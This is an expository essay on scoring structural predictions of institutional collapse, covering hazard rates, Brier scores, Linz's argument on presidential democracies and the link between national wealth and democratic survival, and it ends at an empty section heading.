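# How well structural theories have predicted the collapse of institutions

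## What is a structural prediction of collapse, and how can it be scored?

A structural prediction of collapse is a forecast that a state, bank, currency or other institution will fail, based on lasting features of the institution rather than on particular events or leaders. The reasoning from those features to the institution's likely fate is called a structural argument. The features might be a constitution that sets president against legislature, a debt that grows faster than revenue, or a large generation of young people without work. Political scientists, economists, historians and archaeologists have made such predictions. The political scientist Juan Linz, for example, argued that presidential democracies were more prone to fail than parliamentary ones because of how they divide power.

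### Institutions and how they end

North (1991), in *Institutions*, defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social life, from constitutions to taboos. Hodgson (2019), in *Prospects for institutional research*, describes them as systems of established social rules. Hodgson includes states, banks and firms because organisations have rules about who belongs and who commands. Money also qualifies because it depends on shared rules about value and exchange. The fall of a democracy, a bank failure and the end of a fixed exchange rate can therefore all count as institutional collapses, but they differ so much in speed and frequency that skill at forecasting one is weak evidence of skill at forecasting another.

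Breakdown is the end of a regime or institution in its existing form, as when a democracy becomes a dictatorship. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of a democracy by its own elected government. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, divide it into erosion, which leaves the country a weaker democracy, and reversion, which ends in authoritarian rule; only the second is breakdown. A coup can also cause breakdown without prior backsliding. "Collapse" often means something larger. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, starts from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity. A regime can break down while the society under it keeps its cities, courts and trade.

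### Pressure and trigger

Structural pressure is like the weight of books on a shelf that sags a little further each year as its owner adds more. A trigger is the event that sets off a breakdown which pressure has made possible, like a slammed door that brings the shelf down. A carpenter could have predicted that the shelf was in danger of falling, but not which evening it would fall.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, use earthquakes to draw the same distinction. They argue that pressures build slowly enough to measure and project, while specific triggers may be impossible to predict. Turchin (2020) applied the point to the protests after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd. Police in the United States had already killed about 400 people in the first five months of that year, and nobody could have known which death would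 set off national protests.

The distinction between pressure and triggers is sensible, but it also lets a theorist explain away a failed forecast. If pressure is high and nothing happens, the theorist can say that the trigger has not arrived yet. Turchin and Korotayev make this harder by arguing that pressure itself produces many of the triggers, which implies that one should eventually arrive. The forecast still needs a time limit, because without one no quiet decade can count as evidence against it.

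Roman raises the related objection that class conflict, elite mismanagement and outside threats are present throughout most societies' histories, so their presence just before a collapse does not explain why it came then. *Structure, Agency and the Nicaraguan Revolution* makes a similar point about revolutions, which remain rare even though poverty, oppression and revolutionary movements are common. Advocates of a structural theory can meet this objection only if they treat pressure as a quantity and show that it was unusually high before breakdowns and lower at other times.

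### Comparative, directional and dated claims

Writers on collapse make claims of three different kinds, often in the same chapter, and each kind needs its own test.

A comparative claim is that one type of institution fails more often than another. Testing it means counting failures in both groups and adjusting for other differences between them. If presidential democracies are also poorer, for example, poverty may be the cause of their failures. The test also requires many cases. Suppose one type fails at 2% a year and the other at 4%. A hundred years of observation on each, added up across countries, would yield about two failures against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With two thousand years on each, the expected counts are 40 and 80, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. A single long-lived presidential democracy therefore can't refute this kind of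 claim.

A directional claim is that pressure is rising and that instability will rise with it. To test it, researchers fix a measure in advance, compare its values before and after the forecast, and check the later values against a simple continuation of the earlier trend. Turchin's 2010 forecast of "growing instability" in the United States and western Europe was directional, and Turchin and Korotayev tested it with yearly counts of riots and anti-government demonstrations. Such a test can show that instability rose but not that institutions collapsed, because demonstrations can multiply while the constitution remains in force.

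A dated claim names an institution and a year by which it will fall. Such a claim is easy to check if everyone agrees on what counts as falling, but it yields only one result. Dowding, in *Why Forecast?*, explains why structural theories tend to be weakest at making dated claims. Scientific predictions concern types of event, and forecasting a particular event also requires stable patterns and good data. Astronomers can forecast eclipses but not when a meteorite will hit the White House lawn, and this does not discredit astronomy. By the same reasoning, a comparative theory can be sound even if a date based on it is missed, so its soundness gives little reason to trust such a date.

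Scoring one kind of forecast as if it were another produces wrong scores. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, commissioned a review that treated every old forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the review marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years.

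### Base rates and compounding risk

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group of cases over a defined period, such as two breakdowns a year among a hundred comparable regimes. A hazard rate is the probability that something that has survived so far will fail in the next period, usually a year. A prediction of collapse is informative to the extent that it is more accurate than a forecast based on the base rate alone.

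Small hazards compound. Take an invented republic with a hazard *h* of 2% a year. It survives one year with probability 0.98, two years with probability 0.98 × 0.98, and *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The probability that it fails at some point within *T* years is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

For *h* = 0.02 and *T* = 25, the survival term is about 0.60, so P is about 40%. (Multiplying 2% by 25 gives 50%, which is too high, because the republic can only fall once.) Over 80 years P reaches 80%, so someone who predicts the republic's fall without giving a date is likely to be right within a long lifetime, even without a theory.

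Survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an optimist puts the republic's annual risk of collapse at 2% and a pessimist puts it at 4%. The republic's chance of lasting 25 years is then 60% on the optimist's estimate and 36% on the pessimist's. If it does last, the evidence favours the optimist by 60 to 36, which is less than two to one.

The formula assumes a constant hazard, but structural arguments usually imply that the hazard changes. If pressure raises the republic's hazard from 2% to 5% after ten years, the risk over the full 25 years becomes 1 − (0.98^10 × 0.95^15), or about 62%. Hazards might also fall with age. Roman describes "Lindy's Law", which in Nassim Taleb's later version says that the longer a human project has lasted, the longer its expected remaining life.

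Lead time is the interval between a forecast and the event it concerns. A longer lead time allows more time for reform, but it also makes the event more likely to happen by chance. A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event within the stated period. When breakdowns are rare, even a good warning sign produces many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yearly observations of regimes, 20 end in breakdown. A warning sign appears before 16 of those 20, and also in 196 of the 980 years without a breakdown. Only 16 of the 212 warnings, about 7.5%, are correct. The estimated risk of breakdown is therefore almost four times higher when the sign appears than the 2% average, even though more than nine in ten warnings are false alarms. Counting only the hits or only the false alarms would give a badly wrong estimate of the sign's value.

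### Scoring a probability

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability forecast was good. The Wall Street Journal article *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes a prediction market that put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down President Obama's health-care law. When the court upheld the law, a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong, even though the market had given that outcome a 25% chance.

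The usual remedy is to score many forecasts together. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts, so lower is better. Suppose two forecasters each assess ten states for the coming decade, and both judge the same four to be under pressure. The confident forecaster gives each of those four a 90% chance of breakdown, the cautious one gives each 40%, and both give the other six 10%. A third person knows only that about a fifth of such states break down in a decade, and gives every state a 20% chance.

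| Forecaster | Four states under pressure | Other six states | Brier score if two of the four fall | Brier score if three of the four fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Cautious | 40% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Base rate only | 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.22 |

If two states fall, the confident forecaster has correctly predicted both but still scores slightly worse than someone who knew only the base rate, because the two false alarms at 90% each add 0.81 to the total before averaging. If three fall, the confident forecaster scores better.

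The score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, because exaggerating or hedging makes their expected score worse. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but announces *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

A low score can still mislead when events are rare. A forecaster who answers 0% every year for regimes with a 2% annual chance of collapse scores about 0.02, which looks excellent but requires no insight. Forecasters' scores should therefore be compared with the score from predicting the base rate on the same questions.

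### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Few historical predictions of collapse come with a numerical probability, and people interpret verbal ones very differently. In 1951 American intelligence called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". According to Tetlock and Gardner, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent had meant about 65%, but when he asked colleagues what they had understood by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Ten years later the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba a "fair chance". The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but participants in a poll reported in *Vague verbiage in forecasting* read them as anything from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

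A forecast of a vaguely defined event is as hard to score as one with vague odds. Open Philanthropy examined a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which gives a period but no standard of reliability. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be scored because it gives a measurable level and a date. Predictions of collapse tend to resemble the weather example, and many do not even give a period. In a class recorded by Edge (2015), Tetlock described prominent pundits who present a vivid scenario but leave out its conditions, time frame and likelihood. They can claim credit if something similar happens without risking being proved wrong.

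Later writers can also redefine the outcome. A typology in *Defining Key Concepts*, published by IFES, a foundation that supports elections around the world, uses "democratic breakdown" for rapid and brazen attacks on democratic institutions, and lists Poland since 2016 as a case. Yet Poland's opposition won power through an election in 2023. A 2015 prediction that Polish democracy would break down by 2020 would have been correct under the IFES definition but wrong under the narrower one, which requires the regime to end.

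Remembering only the successful forecasts also skews the score. Tetlock, who ran a long study of expert political forecasts, has written that some lucky hits are inevitable when many forecasters make many forecasts. If a hundred authors each predict the fall of a different state, and each has a 5% chance of being right, about five will be right and look prescient, so a fair score has to include the roughly 95 who were wrong.

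### A correct forecast and a correct mechanism

A forecast can come true for reasons its author never considered. Suppose an economist predicts in 2000 that a certain savings bank will fail by 2015, because its depositors are old and their heirs will move the money elsewhere. If the bank fails in 2012 because a manager hid trading losses, the forecast is correct but the predicted mechanism didn't cause the failure. A forecast can also be wrong even though its author identified a real mechanism. The heirs might start to withdraw their money, and the directors might notice and raise enough new capital to save the bank. The directors may even have acted because they had read the forecast.

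In *On prediction in political science*, Dowding and Miller (2019) distinguish pragmatic from scientific prediction and hold that explanation, the main aim of political science, requires scientific prediction. How much a successful forecast supports a theory depends on how likely the outcome would have been if the theory were false. If the theory gave an event a 70% chance and its rivals gave it 60%, success should barely increase anyone's confidence in the theory. If the rivals gave it 10%, success multiplies the theory's odds against them by seven.

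Most evidence for structural theories comes from past cases whose outcomes the theorist already knew. Philosophers have long disputed whether that matters. According to *State of the field*, a review of the debate, Leibniz, Whewell and Duhem held that, other things being equal, predicting data supports a theory more than accommodating known data does, while Mill and Keynes disagreed. In the study of collapse, a practical reason to favor prediction is that a flexible model can fit chance features of the cases used to build it. An out-of-sample test guards against this by testing the model on other cases. The need for such tests is clear from *The perils of policy by p-value*, in which Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) observed that large statistical studies of conflict had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance on where conflict would begin.

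Retrodiction applies the same idea to history by testing a theory on past events that its author did not use to construct it. Turchin and Korotayev regard it as the main way to test theories of slow social change, because forecasts can't be checked for a decade or more. They concede that the earliest tests of their theory were partly circular, because the sociologist Jack Goldstone had developed it from some of the same cases. Later studies added new cases. But a historian who studies a new case still knows that the revolution happened, and can unintentionally choose the wage series or starting date that best fits the theory. Retrodiction is most convincing when the researcher makes those choices before seeing how well the theory fits. Formal tests are also scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches to history, found 35 works centred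 on this theory, only two of which were designed to test it.

A good out-of-sample record doesn't show why a model works. Haggard and Kaufman's *Democratization During the Third Wave* identifies a similar long-standing weakness in structural theories of democracy, which link development or inequality to regime change without explaining much about the steps between. Those steps can be checked separately from the final outcome. For the savings bank, they can be checked in the deposit ledger. If the heirs were withdrawing money year after year, the economist had found a real weakness, whatever finally closed the bank. If deposits were growing until the week the losses came out, the economist's prediction came true by luck.

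## Did presidential democracies break down as Linz expected?

Juan Linz argued that presidential democracies fail more often than parliamentary ones. The executive in a presidential system serves a fixed term and does not need the legislature's confidence, whereas a majority of legislators can vote out a parliamentary government at any time. Linz first made the argument in 1978 and developed it in a long essay in 1985. He published a short version, "The Perils of Presidentialism", in 1990 and the full one in 1994. Elected governments were then replacing dictatorships in Latin America and elsewhere, and many political scientists concluded that the new democracies should adopt parliamentary constitutions.

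### From two elections to a coup

Linz starts from the fact that voters in a presidential democracy elect both a president and a legislature. Each can claim to speak for the people, and when a disagreement arises between them, "there is no democratic principle to resolve it" (Linz, quoted in Mainwaring and Shugart 1997, *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*).

A fixed term prolongs such disagreements because a president who has lost the support of the public, or even of his own party, stays until the term ends. Linz (1990), in *The Virtues of Parliamentarism*, contrasted Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and Alan García of Peru, who stayed in office though they had become ineffective, with Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez of Spain, who could resign in 1981 when he had lost his authority.

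Presidential contests also tend to be winner-takes-all, because parties can't divide a single office as they divide a cabinet. The political scientist Adam Przeworski later turned this point into a calculation, which *Measuring the Presidential Risk Factor* (Terry 2008) develops. Let *W* be the value of winning an election, *L* the value of losing it, and *p* the loser's chance of winning next time. A loser who accepts defeat gets *L* now and can expect *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* at the next election.

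Suppose, with invented numbers, that each term in government is worth 10, which the winners and losers split 9 to 1 in a presidential system and 6 to 4 in a parliamentary one. If the losers have an even chance of winning next time, accepting defeat is worth 6 to them over the two terms in the presidential system and 9 in the parliamentary one. If they have only one chance in ten, it is worth 2.8 and 8.2 respectively. At those odds, a coup worth 5 to the losers would tempt them only in the presidential system. The argument is therefore strongest in divided societies, where the same group can expect to lose repeatedly. A long fixed term also strengthens it, because people value a distant election less.

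Linz also argued that a president chosen by the whole nation may mistake 35% of the vote for a mandate and treat opponents as a nuisance. He added that direct election lets an outsider with no real party win office, and that such a president has few allies in the legislature and more reason to govern against it.

Cheibub's *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* sets out the last steps of the argument, which lead to deadlock and breakdown, before disputing them. A president who doesn't need legislators' support to stay in office has little reason to build a coalition. Legislators have little reason to obey their parties, because they can't vote down the government and force an early election. Many presidents therefore face hostile or unreliable majorities, and their bills stall. No legal procedure can end the stalemate, so someone looks for an illegal way to end it. Alfred Stepan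 and Cindy Skach, who shared Linz's view, wrote that this system encourages people "to call periodically for military coups" (quoted in Cheibub and Limongi 2002, *Democratic Institutions and Regime Survival*).

### What Linz did and did not predict

Linz wrote that parliamentary government does more for the stability of democracy than presidential government, especially in countries with deep political divisions and many parties. He gave no failure rate, no date and no list of countries where democracy would collapse. The political scientist Donald Horowitz answered Linz's short essay in 1990. *A demokratikus rendszerek összehasonlítása* (Horowitz 2023), a Hungarian translation of that answer, begins with Linz's claim, which Horowitz worried would become accepted wisdom before anyone had examined it properly.

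In his reply, Linz narrowed the claim. He denied that every parliamentary system is safer than every presidential one. He explained that he had written of "likelihood" because the bad consequences of presidentialism need not appear in every presidential system, or lead to breakdown where they do. He treated the United States as an exception. He also observed that rather inept democracies often survive because everyone who matters likes the alternatives even less. His final version was that certain parliamentary systems are more likely than most presidential ones to solve certain problems of multiparty politics. The original claim is more worth testing, because almost no historical record could refute the final version when a defender can choose which parliamentary systems to count.

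### The record from 1946 to 2002

Cheibub's data on every democracy that existed between 1946 and 2002 support Linz on the simplest question, which is whether presidential democracies broke down more often than parliamentary ones. In any given year, a presidential democracy was more than twice as likely to become a dictatorship.

| Form of government | Annual hazard | Expected life | Risk of breakdown within 25 years |
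|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential | 0.0416 | 24 years | about 65% |
| Parliamentary | 0.0171 | 58 years | about 35% |

The expected life is one divided by the hazard, and the last column assumes a constant hazard.

The gap between presidential and parliamentary democracies varied with income. Cheibub and Limongi report that at very low incomes, about one in eight democracies broke down each year, whatever their type of constitution. In richer countries, parliamentary democracies were consistently more durable, and they survived economic crises at least as well as presidential democracies survived periods of growth.

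However, Linz knew about the Latin American coups of the 1960s and 1970s when he wrote, and they helped to suggest his theory, so most of this evidence doesn't test how well it predicts. The figures show that there was something to explain, but they can't show that Linz's explanation was right. The years after 1990 are a fairer test.

### Were presidential systems just in harder places?

Mainwaring and Shugart accepted the main thrust of four of Linz's five criticisms of presidentialism but thought that parliamentary systems had tended to be in countries where democracy was likely to last anyway. They listed the 33 countries that had been democratic without interruption from 1972 to 1994. The totals fit Linz's argument, with 22 parliamentary systems and only six presidential ones, but 15 of the 22 were rich countries that would probably have stayed democratic under presidents too. Among the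 poorer countries on the list, three were presidential and two parliamentary. The parliamentary countries were also more often small or former British colonies, and both traits tend to go with stable democracy. A second list, of younger democracies, added a dozen tiny states, all parliamentary and most of them former British colonies.

These lists contain only survivors, so three poor presidential democracies against two parliamentary ones means little unless we know how many of each kind started out. Linz's observation that few long-established democracies are presidential has the same weakness. Hazard rates avoid it because they also include the democracies that failed. Using such data, Cheibub found that neither income, nor population, nor being in Latin America was enough to explain the gap in survival. Mainwaring and Shugart's objection was a good one, but on this evidence it explains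 only part of the difference.

Their other objection concerned winner-takes-all politics. In Britain, a party with well under half the vote can control both government and legislature for years, while presidents in multiparty systems usually share cabinet posts with other parties. Horowitz made a similar point about Britain. Linz conceded that Margaret Thatcher probably had more power than an American president, but noted that her party could remove her without a constitutional crisis. Conservative legislators forced her out in November 1990. Linz's reply supports his argument about fixed terms better than his argument about winner-takes-all politics, since the opposition gained no power when she left.

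Horowitz objected that Linz had generalised from Latin America. Linz answered that Latin America, South Korea and the Philippines contained nearly all the world's pure presidential systems. Horowitz had also pointed to Nigeria, where a president needed at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states and so had to seek support across ethnic lines. Linz agreed that this rule would tend to produce presidents with broad support, but he thought the prospect of sole control had still encouraged massive rigging of the 1983 election.

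Linz and Horowitz also disagreed about postcolonial Africa, where Horowitz blamed parliamentary constitutions for the failures. Linz replied that in Ghana, Uganda and Senegal the move to authoritarian rule had coincided with a change from parliamentary to presidential government. Such cases are hard to classify in any count of failures. If a prime minister makes himself president and then a dictator, the classification depends on whether the count uses the constitution he started with or the one he adopted.

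### Testing the links in the chain

If Linz's explanation is right, presidents should rarely form coalitions, and democracies should be in more danger when the president lacks a majority or when deadlock sets in. Cheibub tested all three predictions.

Linz had written that coalitions form "only exceptionally" under presidents. Cheibub found that they form less often than in parliamentary systems, but more often than the theory implies. Cheibub and Limongi explain that presidents and prime ministers have much the same reason to offer cabinet posts, since this can win the support of parties that want very different policies. If the talks fail, however, a parliamentary country may face an early election, whereas a president keeps all the posts and continues governing. Parties can also discipline their members without the threat of an election. In Brazil's lower house after 1988, nine out of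 ten representatives voted as their party leaders recommended.

Presidents' parties did often lack a majority, in about 40% of the years between 1946 and 1996. The more important question is whether democracies then broke down more often. Cheibub and Limongi give these yearly rates for presidential democracies:

| Condition | Breakdown rate when present | Breakdown rate when absent |
|---|---|---|
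| President's party lacks a majority | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| All parties in the cabinet together lack a majority | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Seats and veto rules allow deadlock | 3.8% | 3.2% |

Deadlock here means that the president is likely to veto what a legislative majority passes and that the majority is too small to override the veto. Each year, one in 26 democracies broke down under deadlock, slightly more than the one in 31 that broke down without it.

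Cheibub and Limongi go too far when they conclude that the fear of minority presidents has no empirical basis. The breakdown rate was more than 50% higher when the president's party lacked a majority, as Linz would expect. But the percentages imply only about 13 breakdowns in each group, so chance could easily account for the gap. The near-equal rates in the second row suggest that a president without a majority can make up for it by bringing other parties into the cabinet.

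A comparison across the two tables supports Linz less well. Even when the president's party held a majority, presidential democracies broke down at a rate of 2.9% a year, compared with 1.7% for parliamentary democracies. If every president had held a majority and the rate had stayed at 2.9%, about half of the gap between the two systems would have remained, so minority government can't fully explain it.

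The number of parties gives no clearer support. Breakdown was most frequent, at 7.1% a year, when the effective number of parties (a count that gives large parties more weight) was between three and four. It was rarest, at 1.1%, when the number was above five, although that figure rests on about 80 years of observation and probably a single breakdown.

These tests did not cover one part of the theory. Terry points out that Cheibub examined coalitions and deadlock but said little about power-sharing. The losers of a presidential election might turn against democracy because defeat deprives them of too much, even if the legislature is passing laws without difficulty, and counts of seats and vetoes would not show this.

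### Military rule as the rival explanation

Cheibub attributes the gap to the dictatorships that came before. Democracies that follow military rule break down more often than those that follow civilian dictatorships, and presidential democracies more often follow military rule. An invented example shows how this could produce the whole gap even if the constitution had no effect. In it, democracies fail at 6% a year after military rule and at 1% a year otherwise. If 60% of presidential democracies and 15% of parliamentary ones follow military rule, their average failure rates are 4% and 1.75% a year, which are close to the real figures.

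Cheibub tested the idea by estimating how the yearly probability of breakdown varied with the form of government, income and the type of the last dictatorship. As Terry summarises the results, higher income made breakdown less likely, and it was much more likely if the last dictatorship had been military. The form of government had no detectable effect once the model included income and the type of dictatorship.

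That result should not settle the matter. In 2002 Cheibub and Limongi had reported that presidential democracies died sooner than parliamentary ones even when both had the same kind of origin. Cheibub's answer therefore changed within five years, as he changed the data and the model. The two explanations are also hard to separate because they apply to many of the same countries. According to *Why Do Military Dictatorships Become Presidential Democracies?*, which examines 111 transitions to democracy between 1950 and 2017, virtually all military dictatorships that democratise become presidential democracies. The study suggests this is because officers can plan the transition together and prefer a constitution with strong veto powers, which protects their position. If almost no parliamentary democracies follow military rule, any estimate of how well those that do perform rests on very few cases.

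A defender of Linz could also argue that presidentialism may have helped to produce some of the military dictatorships. Chile's presidential democracy fell to a coup in 1973, so the democracy that began there in 1990 counts as one with a military past. If presidentialism helped to cause the earlier breakdown, treating military rule as a separate cause leaves out part of presidentialism's effect.

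Later researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Sing, in *Explaining democratic survival globally (1946-2002)*, used data on 85 countries and agreed with Cheibub that presidential democracies are not intrinsically more likely to collapse. But Sing found that a military past could not explain their breakdowns, contrary to Cheibub's account. *Perils of Parliamentarism* (2009), a study of 131 democracies from 1960 to 2006, partly supports Linz. It found that among democracies that had never broken down, parliamentary ones had a significantly lower risk of a first breakdown, and it argues that the form of government matters indirectly, through a country's earlier record of democracy.

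Terry reanalysed Cheibub's own data in a preliminary paper and divided the democracies by when they began. Presidentialism raised the risk of breakdown for those that began before 1990 and had no discernible effect on later ones. Terry argues that foreign pressure after the Cold War created many democracies that had little support at home and were likely to fail under any constitution. Sierra Leone, for example, entered the data as a presidential democracy in 1996 and left it a year later. Including such cases would make a real effect of presidentialism harder to detect. But the same pattern would appear if presidentialism had become less dangerous, and Latin America gives some reason to think it had.

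### Presidents fell and democracies survived

At the old breakdown rate of 4.16% a year, about eight of 18 presidential democracies would have broken down between 1990 and 2004. In *Latin American Presidencies Interrupted*, Valenzuela (2004) found an elected government in every Latin American country except Cuba and Haiti. This count misses any democracy that failed and recovered between those years, as Peru's did, but the region had plainly done much better than its past suggested. Coups caused 104 of its 277 changes of government between 1930 and 1980, while military interventions caused 7 of 37 between 1980 and 1990.

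Individual presidents fared worse than the democracies they led. *Latin American Presidencies Interrupted* lists thirteen who left office early through impeachment or forced resignation in the two decades to 2004, including Fernando Collor de Mello of Brazil and Fernando de la Rúa of Argentina. Martínez, in *What Can Latin America's Failed Presidencies Teach Current Leaders*, counts more than 20 who failed to finish their terms since the early 1980s.

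In *Explaining military coups and impeachments in Latin America*, Pérez-Liñán and Polga-Hecimovich (2016) compared these departures with the older coups. They recorded how democratically elected presidents in 19 countries lost office, leaving out those who finished their terms, died or resigned because of ill health.

| Period | Removed by a military coup | Removed by a legal procedure |
|---|---|---|
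| 1945–1977 | 17 | 1 |
| 1978–2010 | 4 | 14 |

Eighteen presidents fell in each period, but the usual method had changed from coups to impeachments and resignations. The region had many more democracies in the later period, so the risk to any one president was lower. By 2016 there had been 19 legal removals since 1978. Eight of those presidents were impeached or left because they expected to be, six resigned in a crisis, and five were interim presidents who couldn't complete their terms. Soldiers still intervened now and then, as in Honduras in 2009, but from the early 1990s on no military set up a dictatorship.

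Linz was therefore right that presidential systems would produce bitter crises, but he overestimated how firmly fixed terms would keep presidents in office. Legislatures came to use impeachment somewhat as parliaments use a vote of no confidence. Pérez-Liñán's book on these cases describes crises without breakdown as the dominant form of instability in the region. Not all of these crises were the kind Linz had in mind. *Variation of Executive Instability in Presidential Regimes* divides the removals into personal scandals, reactions to a president's breach of the constitution, and revolts against policy. The removal of a president for taking bribes is weak evidence for Linz's theory, which concerns conflict between rival mandates.

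Pérez-Liñán and Polga-Hecimovich separate the reasons for removing a president from the means available. Recession, mass protest and radical opponents give people a motive. Whether they turn to generals or to legislators depends on how many neighbouring countries have had coups, how much support the president has in the legislature and how committed politicians are to democracy. When most of the region was under military rule, a coup was an effective way to remove a president. As more countries democratised, and regional organisations and Washington became less tolerant of coups, the consequences of staging one became more severe. Linz's theory does not account for this change, although his remark about inept democracies surviving for lack of a better alternative comes close to describing it.

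Presidents can also end a democracy themselves. Pérez-Liñán and Polga-Hecimovich cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that presidentialism raises the risk of a takeover by the incumbent but not of a military coup. Peru has had both a successful takeover and a failed one. Alberto Fujimori, an outsider whose party held a minority of seats, closed Congress in April 1992 with the army's support, and Peruvian democracy broke down much as Linz would have expected. In December 2022 Pedro Castillo, another outsider facing a hostile Congress, tried to dissolve it. The army refused to help, Congress voted him out within hours, and his vice-president took office the same day.

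## Are rich, long-lived democracies safe, as theory said?

Some structural arguments predict that an institution will survive, and the best known of these concerns wealth. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that richer countries were more likely to be democracies, and many readers took this to mean that economic growth turns dictatorships into democracies. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) distinguished that idea from another, that democracies appear for many reasons but last if the country is rich. They found little evidence that growth creates democracy and a great deal that wealth preserves it.

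### The income threshold

Przeworski and Limongi classified the governments of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships. They compared how often democracies broke down at different levels of income per head, measured in 1985 dollars and adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Income per head | Years of democracy observed | Breakdowns | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
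| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| $4,001–6,000 | 220 | 3 | 1.4% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income per head was $6,055 in 1975, the year before a coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that income, and none broke down. Przeworski and Limongi called democracy "impregnable" in rich countries.

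The threshold has no special meaning. It is the income of the richest democracy that had failed, so by definition no democracy in the data failed above it. The 736 years without a breakdown are better evidence, but they don't show that the risk is zero. If the true risk were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in 736 years, and a democracy would have a 10% chance of breaking down within 25 years.

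Przeworski and Limongi explained the pattern by imagining rival groups that can either accept election results and share the national income, or fight for a dictatorship in which the winner takes everything. Extra income matters less to people who already have plenty, so winning is worth less in a rich country. Fighting also destroys capital, and a rich economy takes longer to recover.

The point about extra income requires a stronger assumption than it seems to. Suppose that seizing power would double a group's income. If every doubling adds the same amount to well-being, as economists often assume, dictatorship is worth as much to a rich group as to a poor one. The gain shrinks as income rises only if the value of extra income falls faster than that. Otherwise the explanation depends entirely on the cost of fighting. Przeworski and Limongi presented the mechanism as an intuitive story and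 did not test it, though they checked one rival explanation, that income merely stands in for education. Education helped democracies survive, but income had a much stronger effect.

### Richer democracies that failed

*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) lists the richest democracies to have failed according to several databases. Malaysia failed in 2014 at an income of $22,000 (in 2011 dollars), Poland in 2016 at $25,000, Turkey in 2018 at $19,000 and Hungary in 2018 at $26,000. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1985 and 2011, so Argentina's income in 1975 would be very roughly $13,000 on the same scale, well below all four.

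Of the four, Malaysia and Poland are doubtful counterexamples. Przeworski and Limongi classified Malaysia as a dictatorship throughout the period they studied, so its failure in 2014 would not have counted as the end of a democracy under their rules. Poland only stopped being classified as a "liberal democracy", which requires strong courts and civil liberties as well as fair elections. Turkey and Hungary are stronger counterexamples, because databases that had counted both as democracies stopped doing so.

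The claim that no democracy fails above Argentina's income is therefore false, at least on these measures. The claim that rich democracies fail less often than poor ones has held up much better. Treisman found that 73% of breakdowns in the Polity database were in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000. He also proposed new limits. Leaving aside foreign occupation, no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years. But like Argentina's income, these limits are only the highest values seen in past breakdowns, and later cases can exceed them.

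### Treisman's estimates for the United States

Treisman used the history of all these democracies to estimate each one's yearly hazard from its income, growth, age, past breakdowns, neighbours and form of government. He repeated the exercise with several definitions of democracy. Polity rates countries on political competition and limits on the executive, Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties, and V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) combines ratings by experts on each country. The Lexical Index records whether a country meets basic electoral standards. For a country with the characteristics of the United States, using the latest data available in 2021, he obtained these figures:

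| Event | Annual hazard | Risk within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls below Polity's threshold for democracy | 0.04% | about 1% |
| Falls below V-Dem's threshold for democracy | 0.07% | about 2% |
| Loses Freedom House's "free" status | 0.6% | about 14% |
| Falls below the Lexical Index threshold | 0.00002% | under 0.001% |

The last column assumes the risk is the same every year. On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to stop being a democracy than the United States was in 2018. The US economy would have had to shrink by about 62% in a year for the country's risk to match Chile's in 1972, the year before its coup.

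Treisman warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and the highest is 30,000 times the lowest. They also depend on extrapolation, because American income was about $55,000 in 2018, more than twice that of any democracy on his list of failures. No past breakdown therefore shows whether the model is right about countries that rich. The final version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), still described the odds as "extremely low".

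His best test of the theory covered the whole world. He fitted a model to data up to 1999, using only income and state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its policies), then applied it to the years 2000 to 2018. It predicted 22 breakdowns on the Polity measure, and there were 22. For Freedom House it predicted 24 and there were 22, and for the Lexical Index it predicted 30 and there were 31. It did badly only with V-Dem's definition, predicting 19 breakdowns when there were 40. The model used each later year's actual income, so nobody could have made this forecast in 1999. But the result shows that the relationship between wealth and democratic survival persisted after the period in which researchers discovered it. Many of the democracies created after 1974 were poor, and they failed about as often as poor democracies had before.

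### From coups to elected leaders

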